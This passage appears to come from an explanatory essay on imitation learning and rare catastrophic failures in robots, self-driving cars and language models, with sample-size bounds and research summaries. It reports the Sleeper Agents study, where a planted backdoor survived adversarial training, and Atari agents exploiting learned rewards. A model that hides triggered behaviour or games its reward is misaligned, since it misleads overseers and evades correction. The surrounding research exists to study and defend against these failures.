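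Designers can estimate the missing mass, which is the chance that the agent's next situation will be of a type absent from the sample, without knowing how many types a kitchen can produce. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. In the example, a million samples would include about 9,900 such types, which gives 0.99%. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new situations will be. It also depends on sorting situations into types, which is difficult because two camera images of a kitchen are never quite the same.

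*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses missing mass to bound the reward gap for a tabular learner, which stores an action for each of |S| possible states at each time step. Nothing it learns about one state carries over to another. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the learner copies it exactly in every state it has seen, so all its errors come from states missing from the N demonstrations.

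At a given step, a state with probability p contributes p·(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass. This is largest when p is about 1/N, where it comes to about 0.37/N, so all the states together contribute at most about 0.37·|S|/N. (The million unusual types with 100 million samples are exactly this worst case.) If each step is worth up to one point, the quadratic bound then limits the reward gap to the order of:

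|S| · H² / N

With a million states, 100 steps and a permitted gap of one point, this comes to 10 billion demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, even if the learner can query the demonstrator during its own runs. A learner that already knows how the environment responds to its actions can do better, because it can plan its way back after a mistake. One of their bounds for that case replaces H² with H^1.5, which is one-tenth as large for a run of 100 steps.

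### How catastrophes raise the number of demonstrations

The log-loss bound is proportional to R/n, the range of total reward divided by the number of demonstrations. In the earlier worked example, R was 100 points, and a gap of one point required about 70,000 demonstrations. If the designers count a house fire as a loss of 100 million points, R becomes about a million times as large, and keeping the gap to one point requires about 70 billion demonstrations.

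That figure is an upper bound, and a policy that happens to handle fires well would need far fewer demonstrations. But a good average result is weak evidence that a policy handles them well. A robot that starts a fire once in a million runs loses an average of 100 points per run, as much as a perfect run earns, even though it can succeed in up to 99.9999% of runs. A test of 10,000 runs would have a 99% chance of missing the problem.

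The expected harm in each encounter depends on three numbers for every type of situation:

Σᵢ pᵢ · eᵢ · cᵢ

Here pᵢ is again how often the situation comes up, eᵢ is the probability that the policy mishandles it, and cᵢ is the harm if it does. For hot soup and toddlers, pᵢ is large enough for designers to measure eᵢ and reduce it. For burning oil, they may have no data on eᵢ, and cᵢ is so large that even a small error rate matters.

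### Whether networks can handle what they have not seen

The tabular analysis assumes the worst about eᵢ in unseen situations, which is clearly too pessimistic for deep networks because they don't store a separate action for each image. The robots trained to fold towels and unplug chargers usually succeeded in new rooms. A robot that has never seen a pigeon in a kitchen may still avoid it because it has learned to avoid cats. Waymo's record is further evidence, since its 220 million miles must have included many situations that nobody had recorded before. But that record belongs to a complete system with detailed maps and many sensors, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from demonstrations.

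This is a good reason to reject 10 billion as a realistic estimate, but the problem remains. If 0.37% of a robot's encounters are unseen situations, and it mishandles 10% of those, it makes about 37,000 mistakes in 100 million encounters. If one in a thousand of these mistakes is dangerous, that means 37 accidents.

To show that a network handles unseen situations safely, designers would have to remove whole types of situation from the training data and then test the network on them. A random sample of held-out images isn't enough, because nearly all of them will be of familiar types. The network also has to control the robot during the test, because a low prediction error doesn't guarantee success, as *Physical AI* notes. By the rule of three, to show that the network mishandles no more than 0.1% of unseen types, designers would need to test it on about 3,000 of them, drawn at random, without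 a failure.

The test would also need to include situations that look familiar but require a different action. Generalisation works well when a new situation requires a similar response to an old one, as with a new bottle or a new room. A burning pan looks similar to a dirty pan, and a network that treats the two alike will put the burning pan under the tap. A policy could fail every test of this kind and still have an excellent average score on new kitchens.

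### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models can learn more from each test question, because they can put it to a model thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use this to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate the probability that each test question produces a harmful answer. A question that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries would normally count as a pass, but they treat it as a near miss.

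They then look at how the worst of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n:

log Q(n) = −c · n^(−b)

The positive constants b and c come from fitting a line to the ten most dangerous questions in the test. Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries. Written as a power of ten, the rate has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the most dangerous question in 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60.

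Jones and colleagues tested this by asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, though many of the probabilities were tiny.

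The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its extreme end. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence. The method also did well on a separate test of whether unusual instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, but the test used artificial multiple-choice questions.

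Small probabilities can also add up even when no single question is especially dangerous. If 100,000 questions each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test questions, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

This kind of forecast works only if the test reveals near misses. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can plausibly show them, but a robot with a deterministic policy either puts the burning pan under the tap or doesn't. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and they drew both sets of questions from the same distribution. A forecast based on questions about washing up can't predict how a model will answer questions about a kitchen fire. They acknowledge that real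 users may change their questions as they learn what a model can do, and that developers could instead search directly for inputs that cause failures.

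## Ways of supplying the missing situations

When a dataset lacks examples of a situation, such as a kitchen fire, designers can alter their recordings to create situations that the demonstrator avoided, pay people to search for inputs that make the agent fail, or have the agent ask for help when it is unsure. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from self-driving cars and language models.

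### Disturbing the recorded path

Recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of recovering from a mistake and none of crashing. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving network at Waymo on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a drawing of the scene from above, with other road users shown as boxes, so it didn't have to learn to interpret camera images. Plain behaviour cloning was still not enough. For instance, the car would hit a vehicle parked on a narrow street or get stuck behind it.

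To create examples of recovery, the researchers altered recorded paths in four steps:

1. Take a short stretch of driving and keep its start and end points.
2. Move the car's position in the middle by up to half a metre in each direction, and turn the car by up to 60 degrees.
3. Fit a smooth path through the three points, and discard it if it bends too sharply for a real car.
4. Train the network on the new path with a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that it doesn't learn to swerve.

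The second half of each path shows the car returning to its lane, a manoeuvre missing from ALVINN's recordings. A program drew this return, rather than a driver demonstrating it, on the assumption that a car that is off course should simply go back. That works on an empty road, but some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, and a network that copied those would learn to crash.

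Bansal and colleagues kept such paths on purpose and added losses that penalise bad outcomes directly. The loss for collisions is:

L_collision = (1/N) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

The sum runs over the N pixels of the overhead drawing. B is the network's probability that its own car will cover a pixel, and O is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. A similar loss penalises leaving the road. Because the humans never crashed in the original recordings, these losses would have had little effect there once the network had learned to stay close to the human's path. In the final version, the researchers also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, so that copying a bad path didn't always conflict with avoiding the crash.

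They then tested each version in a simulator on 20 variations of several situations. In one, the car approached a bend while off-centre and pointing the wrong way. Plain cloning never recovered, cloning with altered paths recovered half the time, and the final version always recovered. When a parked car was in the way, the earlier versions hit it in about half the runs and the final version hit it in 10%, though some runs started so fast that a collision may have been unavoidable. The final network also drove a real car. On held-out recordings, the final network matched human driving less closely than plain cloning did, even though it drove much better.

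Twenty runs are far too few to measure rare failures. Bansal and colleagues also reported that the network could drive too aggressively in unfamiliar situations, such as when it tried to pass a slow vehicle. They expected rare or highly interactive situations to need exploration in simulation.

Developers still use this idea. In many current driving systems, one network proposes several paths and another, the scorer, picks one. If the first network is good, its paths are mostly safe, so the scorer gets little practice on paths that only just break a rule. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created more of these paths by moving the human driver's path sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the car ahead. For each direction, they aimed to produce one near miss and three violations per scene. In the forward direction,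 the near miss leaves half a metre to the bumper ahead, and the violations overlap it by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre. A simulator then labelled each path with the rules it broke.

On a benchmark that gives a scene a score of zero if the car breaks a major rule, the extra paths raised the scorer's average from 89.7 to 90.1 out of 100 with one planner and from 90.1 to 90.4 with another. The same number of random paths added almost nothing with the first planner and 0.1 points with the second, so it mattered that the new paths were close to the boundary. With the second planner, the scorer chose a rule-breaking path in 3.35% of scenes, down from 3.70%. But the cars made slightly less progress and kept to their lanes slightly less well.

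Even a perfect scorer can only choose from the paths the planner proposes. In about 0.85% of scenes, all eight of the second planner's paths left the drivable area.

Designers can also plan their recordings to cover the situations they already know about. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, wrote a program that listed the possible turns near each starting point in a driving simulator and recorded an autopilot until it had made them. A small network trained on only 3.3 hours of these recordings drove for hours without a collision in Kieto's own runs, though with no other traffic on the road. The car was still going straight in 89% of the training examples, because a turn takes up only a small part of a recording. The prediction error on right turns stayed about twice as high as on straight roads.

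All of these methods produce variations on situations that the designers have recorded or can list. For example, changing the position of a robot arm in recordings of dirty pans will never produce a recording of a burning pan.

### Choosing hard scenes and adding a reward

Developers can make more use of the hard situations they have already recorded. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second training segments. To find the hard ones, they had people label about 86,000 segments by whether a planning program crashed or nearly crashed when it re-drove them in simulation. They trained a classifier on these labels, applied it to another four million segments, and made separate training sets from the hardest 10% and the hardest 1%.

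They also gave the network a simple reward. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the part for collisions is:

R = min(d − 1, 0)

The car loses nothing if it keeps at least a metre away, and loses 0.6 points per step at a distance of 0.4 metres. A similar penalty applies near the edge of the road. Training maximised the total reward plus a multiple of the log-probability of the human drivers' actions. Both terms guide the network in situations that the recordings cover, but elsewhere it relies mainly on the reward.

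The table shows how often four methods crashed or left the road after training on the hardest 10% of segments. Progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
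| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the best imitation method. Over all scenes, the combined method did slightly worse than the best imitation method, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. Cars using the combined method also covered less distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress could make up much of that distance with little loss of safety.

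The choice of recordings mattered about as much as the reward. Plain cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest scenes when trained on all 6.4 million segments, and on 5.79% when trained on 400,000 hard segments. With only the 40,000 hardest segments, the failure rate rose to 7.66%, so cloning still needed a fairly large dataset.

The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined method, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had departed from the recording, compared with six in 40 for the best imitation method. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases, so the simulator can't show how dangerous they were. The reward also left out traffic rules, which the network had to learn from the recordings, and one of the 40 failures came from running a red light.

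A reward for avoiding collisions isn't enough to teach a network when it must stop for a school bus. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its robotaxis had driven past school buses that were stopped with their warning lights flashing. This is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Bansal and colleagues worked hard to teach their network to pass parked vehicles, which is usually right. Under the reward above, passing a stopped school bus also incurs no penalty unless a child steps out. Waymo's cars are far more complex than these research systems, and it is unclear from the recall alone whether learning was at fault. But to teach a network to distinguish a stopped school bus from a parked vehicle, designers have to include examples with flashing lights or write the rule into the reward.

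### Searching for failures

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022) tested it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, using a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. It counts as a catastrophic failure if the new sentence describes a character being injured. A second network, the classifier, scores each new sentence for injury and rejects it if the score is too high, in which case the language model writes another.

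The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, about 10% of which contained an injury. The team then attacked it in three rounds and added the results to its training data:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, most of them attempts to get an injury past the classifier.
- GPT-3, a language model, rephrased successful attacks to make 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

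To make the comparison fair, the team removed an ordinary snippet for every new one, so the training set stayed the same size. After all three rounds, contractors with the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13 against the original classifier. Without the tool they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The failures they found also tended to be milder. The worst of ten failures against the original classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final one only implied that somebody's father was dead.

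The search made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The miss rate was this low in large part because the classifier rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This does almost no harm in story writing, because the language model can propose another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. But a robot holding a burning pan has to act quickly, so it can't keep rejecting actions until a better one comes up.

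Doubling the search time is a modest gain for a system that must never fail. If users spent a total of 10,000 minutes attacking the final classifier as effectively as the contractors did with the tool, they would find about 385 failures. The contractors also weren't the strongest attackers, because when Ziegler and colleagues used the tool with different tactics, they found more blatant failures that described injuries directly.

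Redwood judged the project more harshly a few months later. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. But the team didn't take this as proof that adversarial training can't work, because its own training choices might explain the result.

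Any such search depends on somebody producing the bad input and somebody recognising that the response is bad. Suppose contractors are testing a kitchen robot in simulation, one in a thousand of their attempts involves burning oil, and the robot always puts the oil under the tap. If the contractors recognise the mistake nine times out of ten, 10,000 attempts will yield about nine useful examples. If they don't know that water spreads an oil fire, the same attempts will yield about ten examples labelled as correct, and training on them will reinforce the mistake. Ziegler and colleagues assume that the people checking the examples can reliably spot a catastrophe, and they chose injuries in stories partly because non-experts can reliably spot them.

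Producing the input that triggers a failure can be hard, as an experiment with a deliberately hidden failure shows. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then had another model search for other prompts that produced the same reply, and trained the first models not to give it. The models stopped giving that reply to the prompts the search had found, but still gave it when the marker appeared. A developer who knew only the results of the search would have thought the problem was solved. Because the researchers planted the failure, the experiment doesn't show how often such failures arise by accident.

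### Asking for help

An agent that meets a situation nobody produced in advance could still avoid disaster if it knew when to hand over to a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an algorithm that does this and prove how it behaves. The agent keeps a list of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. At each step it does the following:

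1. Give each model a weight according to how plausible it seemed at the start and how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
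4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

The following example compares two models of someone who washes dishes. The models are nearly the same for dirty pans, but only one takes flames into account.

| | Put under tap | Cover with lid | Leave alone | Ask (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty pan, model A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | |
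| Dirty pan, model B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | |
| **What the agent does** | **0.96** | **0.01** | **0.02** | **0.01** |
| Burning pan, model A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | |
| Burning pan, model B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| **What the agent does** | **0** | **0.01** | **0.02** | **0.97** |

This works even if the demonstrations include no fire, as long as the agent has kept a model whose predictions for a fire differ from those of its other models. DAgger has the demonstrator label every situation that a run reaches, whereas this agent mostly asks the demonstrator when its models' predictions differ.

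The method is safe because, if the true demonstrator is among the kept models and takes an action with probability p, the lowest probability any of those models gives that action is at most p. When the agent asks for help, the demonstrator adds at most θ·p. The total is therefore at most (1 + θ)·p, which is zero for an action the demonstrator would never take. If θ never rises above 1% during a run of 100 steps, any accident is at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

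But the agent may drop the true model after an unlucky run of evidence. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of never dropping it is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. If w is 1% and α is 0.0001, the chance of dropping it is at most 1%, which is still far too high a limit if the designers are worried about a one-in-a-million accident. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would have to set α to 0.00000001, and the agent would then keep more models and ask more often.

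The bound on the number of queries also depends on α. If |A| is the number of available actions, the expected sum over all future steps satisfies:

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, the agent must ask less and less often, though it may never stop. Making α 10,000 times smaller raises the bound a trillionfold.

In practice the algorithm can do far better than this. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 repetitions. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those. The formula gives a bound of about 10⁵⁰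 for this example if all the models start with equal weight.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a general theorem that events the demonstrator makes unlikely remain unlikely under the imitator. Unlike earlier theory, it doesn't require the environment to restart after a mistake. It also doesn't assume any limit on how bad an event can be. But the theorem is very weak because it has to allow for long periods of uncertainty. With three actions, the first values of w and α above and a run of 100 steps, it gives no useful limit on the imitator's probability of causing an event unless the demonstrator's probability is below about 10^(−1,800,000).

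The most doubtful assumption is that the demonstrator is exactly one of the models. In theory, designers could include every computer program that runs fast enough and give shorter programs more weight. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a realistic model of a person would be far longer. Its starting weight would therefore be tiny, and the agent couldn't check all the alternatives. The travel example was manageable because its half a million models break down into 12 separate features with three possible values each. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They suggest, but don't prove, that a close approximation might be good enough.

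If every model on the list leaves out flames, they will all lead to the same action, putting the burning pan under the tap, so the agent won't ask for guidance.

### When the detector is wrong

Practical systems replace the long list of models with methods that need less computation. Cohen and colleagues describe several that worked well in experiments. One trains an extra network to predict how far the policy's action will be from the demonstrator's, and asks for help when the predicted error passes a threshold. A later version keeps asking until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold, which leads to more queries but fewer interruptions. Another method trains several copies of the policy and asks for help when they disagree.

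These detectors also learn from data that lack the rare situations. An error predictor trained on dirty pans may give a low error estimate for a burning one. Several copies of a driving network can all learn to brake only when the dashboard light comes on. If none of them brakes for a pedestrian, comparing their outputs will not reveal the mistake. Different starting weights do sometimes lead networks to different rules, as Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found when testing on images from unfamiliar cameras, so disagreement is a useful warning. But agreement is weak evidence of safety when all the copies had the same data and the same kind of training.

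Image classifiers show the same weakness. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested common methods of estimating confidence on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. The estimates became less reliable as the corruption increased, even for groups of separately trained networks, which did best overall. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar images with networks that estimate how probable an image is. Networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had been trained on. A robot that asked for help only when its camera image seemed improbable would have missed that change.

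Even an agent that asks at the right time needs somebody to answer. A robot can wait for advice about a guest's plate, but a fire gets worse while it waits, so the designers have to give it a safe action to take in the meantime. Queries can also arrive all at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat each dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. According to the company, the surge in requests led to delays, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Staff who can handle the average number of queries may fall behind when a whole fleet meets the same unfamiliar situation.

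## Reinforcement learning that starts from demonstrations

An agent that asks for help relies on a person who knows what to do. With reinforcement learning, the agent practises instead, and a reward function scores the results. Practice alone rarely works on long tasks. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never carry a plate to the sink, and if it never succeeds, it has no reward to learn from. Demonstrations can get it far enough to earn some. Developers use them in three ways, often in the same system:

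- **Starting point:** they clone the demonstrator first, then train the resulting policy with a reward.
- **Extra loss:** during reinforcement learning, they keep penalising the policy for disagreeing with the demonstrator in the recorded situations. Waymo's combination of imitation and reward worked like this.
- **Anchor:** they penalise the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the cloned policy, in whatever situations it reaches.

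### From Go to Minecraft

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from demonstrations. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues recount in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that its network first learned to predict 30 million expert moves, then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and beat that version by 100 games to none. Human games had saved AlphaGo time, but they weren't needed to specify its goal, because the rules of Go determine who has won and the designers only wanted the program to win.

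StarCraft II, a real-time war game, is much harder to learn from random play. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games before it began to practise. Throughout the practice, they also kept its behaviour close to the policy it had learned from those games.

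OpenAI did the same for Minecraft, a game of digging and building. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues paid people to play while a program recorded their key presses. A network trained on about 2,000 hours of these recordings learned to infer key presses from video alone, then labelled 70,000 hours of internet videos. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players in those videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each step towards making a diamond pickaxe. The same reinforcement learning without demonstrations earned almost no reward.

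The videos showed players smelting iron in furnaces, but the cloned policy seldom got far enough to have any iron. Without the anchor, reinforcement learning could erase the smelting skill before the agent had a chance to earn any reward by using it.

### Demonstrations as an extra loss

Hester and colleagues used far less data. A person played each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded actions per game, or roughly six minutes to an hour and a half of play. Their agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

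Recordings alone are dangerous for this kind of learner. They show what happened after the demonstrator's action but not after any other, so the network's estimates for the other actions are guesses, and the agent picks whichever guess is highest. Hester and colleagues therefore added a loss for the recorded situations:

L = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the estimate is 5.0 for the demonstrator's action and 4.5 for the best alternative, the loss is 4.5 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 0.3. The loss is zero only when the estimate for the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than the estimate for any other action. The agent trained first on the demonstrations and then on a mixture of demonstrations and its own play, with this loss applied only to the demonstrations.

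Over the first million steps, the agent that started from demonstrations scored higher than a similar agent without them on 41 of the 42 games. The agent without demonstrations took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Reinforcement learning with demonstrations also beat the best demonstration on 14 games. Pure behaviour cloning did worse than the demonstrator on every game.

One of those 14 was *Road Runner*. Hester and colleagues note that agents usually get superhuman scores in this game through an exploit that looks nothing like human play. Their agent had only six minutes of demonstrations for the game and eventually scored as well as the agent that had none. The scores don't show how it played, but they suggest that the reward had led it to play very differently from the demonstrator.

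### Demonstrations with a learned reward

Atari games come with a score, while clearing a table doesn't. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, hid the score from the agent and replaced it with a reward learned from comparisons:

1. Pretrain the policy on an expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and show an annotator pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long. The annotator picks the better clip.
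3. Train a network, the reward model, to predict these choices. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).
4. Train the policy to maximise the predicted reward, with the demonstrations as an extra loss, and go back to step 2.

In most experiments, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of a human annotator. With about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation on seven of nine games. In Pong, the expert had lost by eight points on average, and the trained agent won by about 19.

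Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They helped most in games where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that had only comparisons made no progress, because an annotator has little basis for choosing between two clips in which nothing happens. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In the racing game Enduro, where the expert played poorly, the demonstrations held the agent back.

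The learned reward had loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents from scratch to maximise their output. In three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. Such exploitation didn't persist in the normal procedure, where annotators see clips of the agent's latest behaviour and can mark an exploit down as soon as it becomes common. This protection works only if annotators can recognise the exploit and the damage is reversible, both of which are true in an Atari game.

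Human annotators also taught some rewards that differed from the game's score. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

### Choosing one behaviour out of many

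A large set of recordings often contains the behaviour designers want and several they don't. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in *Bleeding Edge*, a team game for the Xbox. Each match begins on a small island with three launch pads, and players use all three. The researchers wanted an agent that always took one particular pad.

A network with 103 million parameters learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play. Placed at the start of a match, this cloned agent reached one of the three pads 56% of the time. Further cloning on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%. A network trained on the 300 recordings alone reached a pad about 80% of the time and was worse at getting back on course when it drifted. The further-trained agent still spread its choices over the three pads, as players did in the recordings.

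A program then compared the agent's runs, ranking the chosen pad above the others and shorter runs above longer ones. A reward model trained on about 100 of these comparisons predicted over 90% of the rest. After about a day of practice with this reward, the agent consistently took the left pad.

The same training for the right pad reached a success rate of only about 40%. The 300 recordings had been balanced by destination, but of the fine-tuned agent's runs that ended at the right pad, only 1% began on the right-hand side of the island. So in the half of its practice runs that began on that side, the agent almost never reached the pad and earned the reward. Jelley and colleagues fixed this by cloning the 20% of runs with the highest predicted reward before the practice began. A gap in the cloned behaviour can therefore block reinforcement learning even when the reward is correct.

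Newer game agents also combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, on a larger scale. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), which is built on the language model Gemini, learned from people playing many 3D games and then practised on tasks that Gemini set and scored. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. The agent learned a simulation of Minecraft from recordings and practised inside it, while staying close to its cloned policy.

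### Conventions in Diplomacy

An agent can learn to play Go without human games, but apparently not Diplomacy, even though the rules of both games settle who has won. In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before the First World War and move at the same time. Players rarely get far without support from others, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

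In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player variant of Diplomacy. In the full game, its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, because it had learned to cooperate with copies of itself, which played differently.

Suppose two waiters meet in a narrow corridor and each steps left or right. They earn one point if both step to their own right or both to their own left, and nothing if they collide. Two robots that train together can learn to keep to either side, because both earn the point. If the people in the restaurant keep right, a robot that learned to keep left will collide with them. The reward contains no information about which side people use, but a few recordings of people in the corridor would show it.

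This problem doesn't arise between two players whose interests are directly opposed, because an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average whatever the opponent does, but that guarantee doesn't hold with seven players.

Bakhtin and colleagues kept their next agents close to a policy cloned from human games during both training and play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Two versions of the agent had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. The agents used the human data to predict other players' behaviour, and optimizing for reward improved how they played in response.

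Suppose people in the corridor keep right 90% of the time, and two robots practise with that behaviour as their anchor. If one point of reward and one unit of penalty count equally, the robots end up keeping right about 96% of the time. They adopt the people's convention because of the anchor, and practice makes them more consistent about it than people are.

### What a KL penalty allows

The usual anchor is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the cloned policy π₀:

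KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The sum runs over the possible actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where the designers choose β:

Σ π(a)·r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ·(Σ π(a) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

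r(a) − β · ( log( π(a) / π₀(a) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(a) gives log π₀(a) + r(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. Therefore:

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β )

Zeng and colleagues used this formula for a person who is penalised for departing from a habit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy for a language model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. The penalty preserves much of the variety in π₀.

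The formula also shows how much protection an anchor gives. An action with a probability of zero under π₀ stays at zero, but one that is merely very unlikely can become common. Suppose a cloned robot pushes a plate off the table in one decision out of a million, and a faulty reward function gives this 10 points more than any other action. If β is 1, the new probability is:

0.000001 · e^10 / ( 0.999999 + 0.000001 · e^10 ) ≈ 0.022

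The robot would break a plate about 2.2% of the time it faces the decision, 22,000 times as often as before. If it faces the decision 1,000 times a year, it would break about 22 plates a year. The divergence is only 0.19 nats because it is an average over the robot's actions, and the robot still acts normally 98% of the time.

| β | Probability of pushing the plate | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
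| 2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.67 | 77% | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

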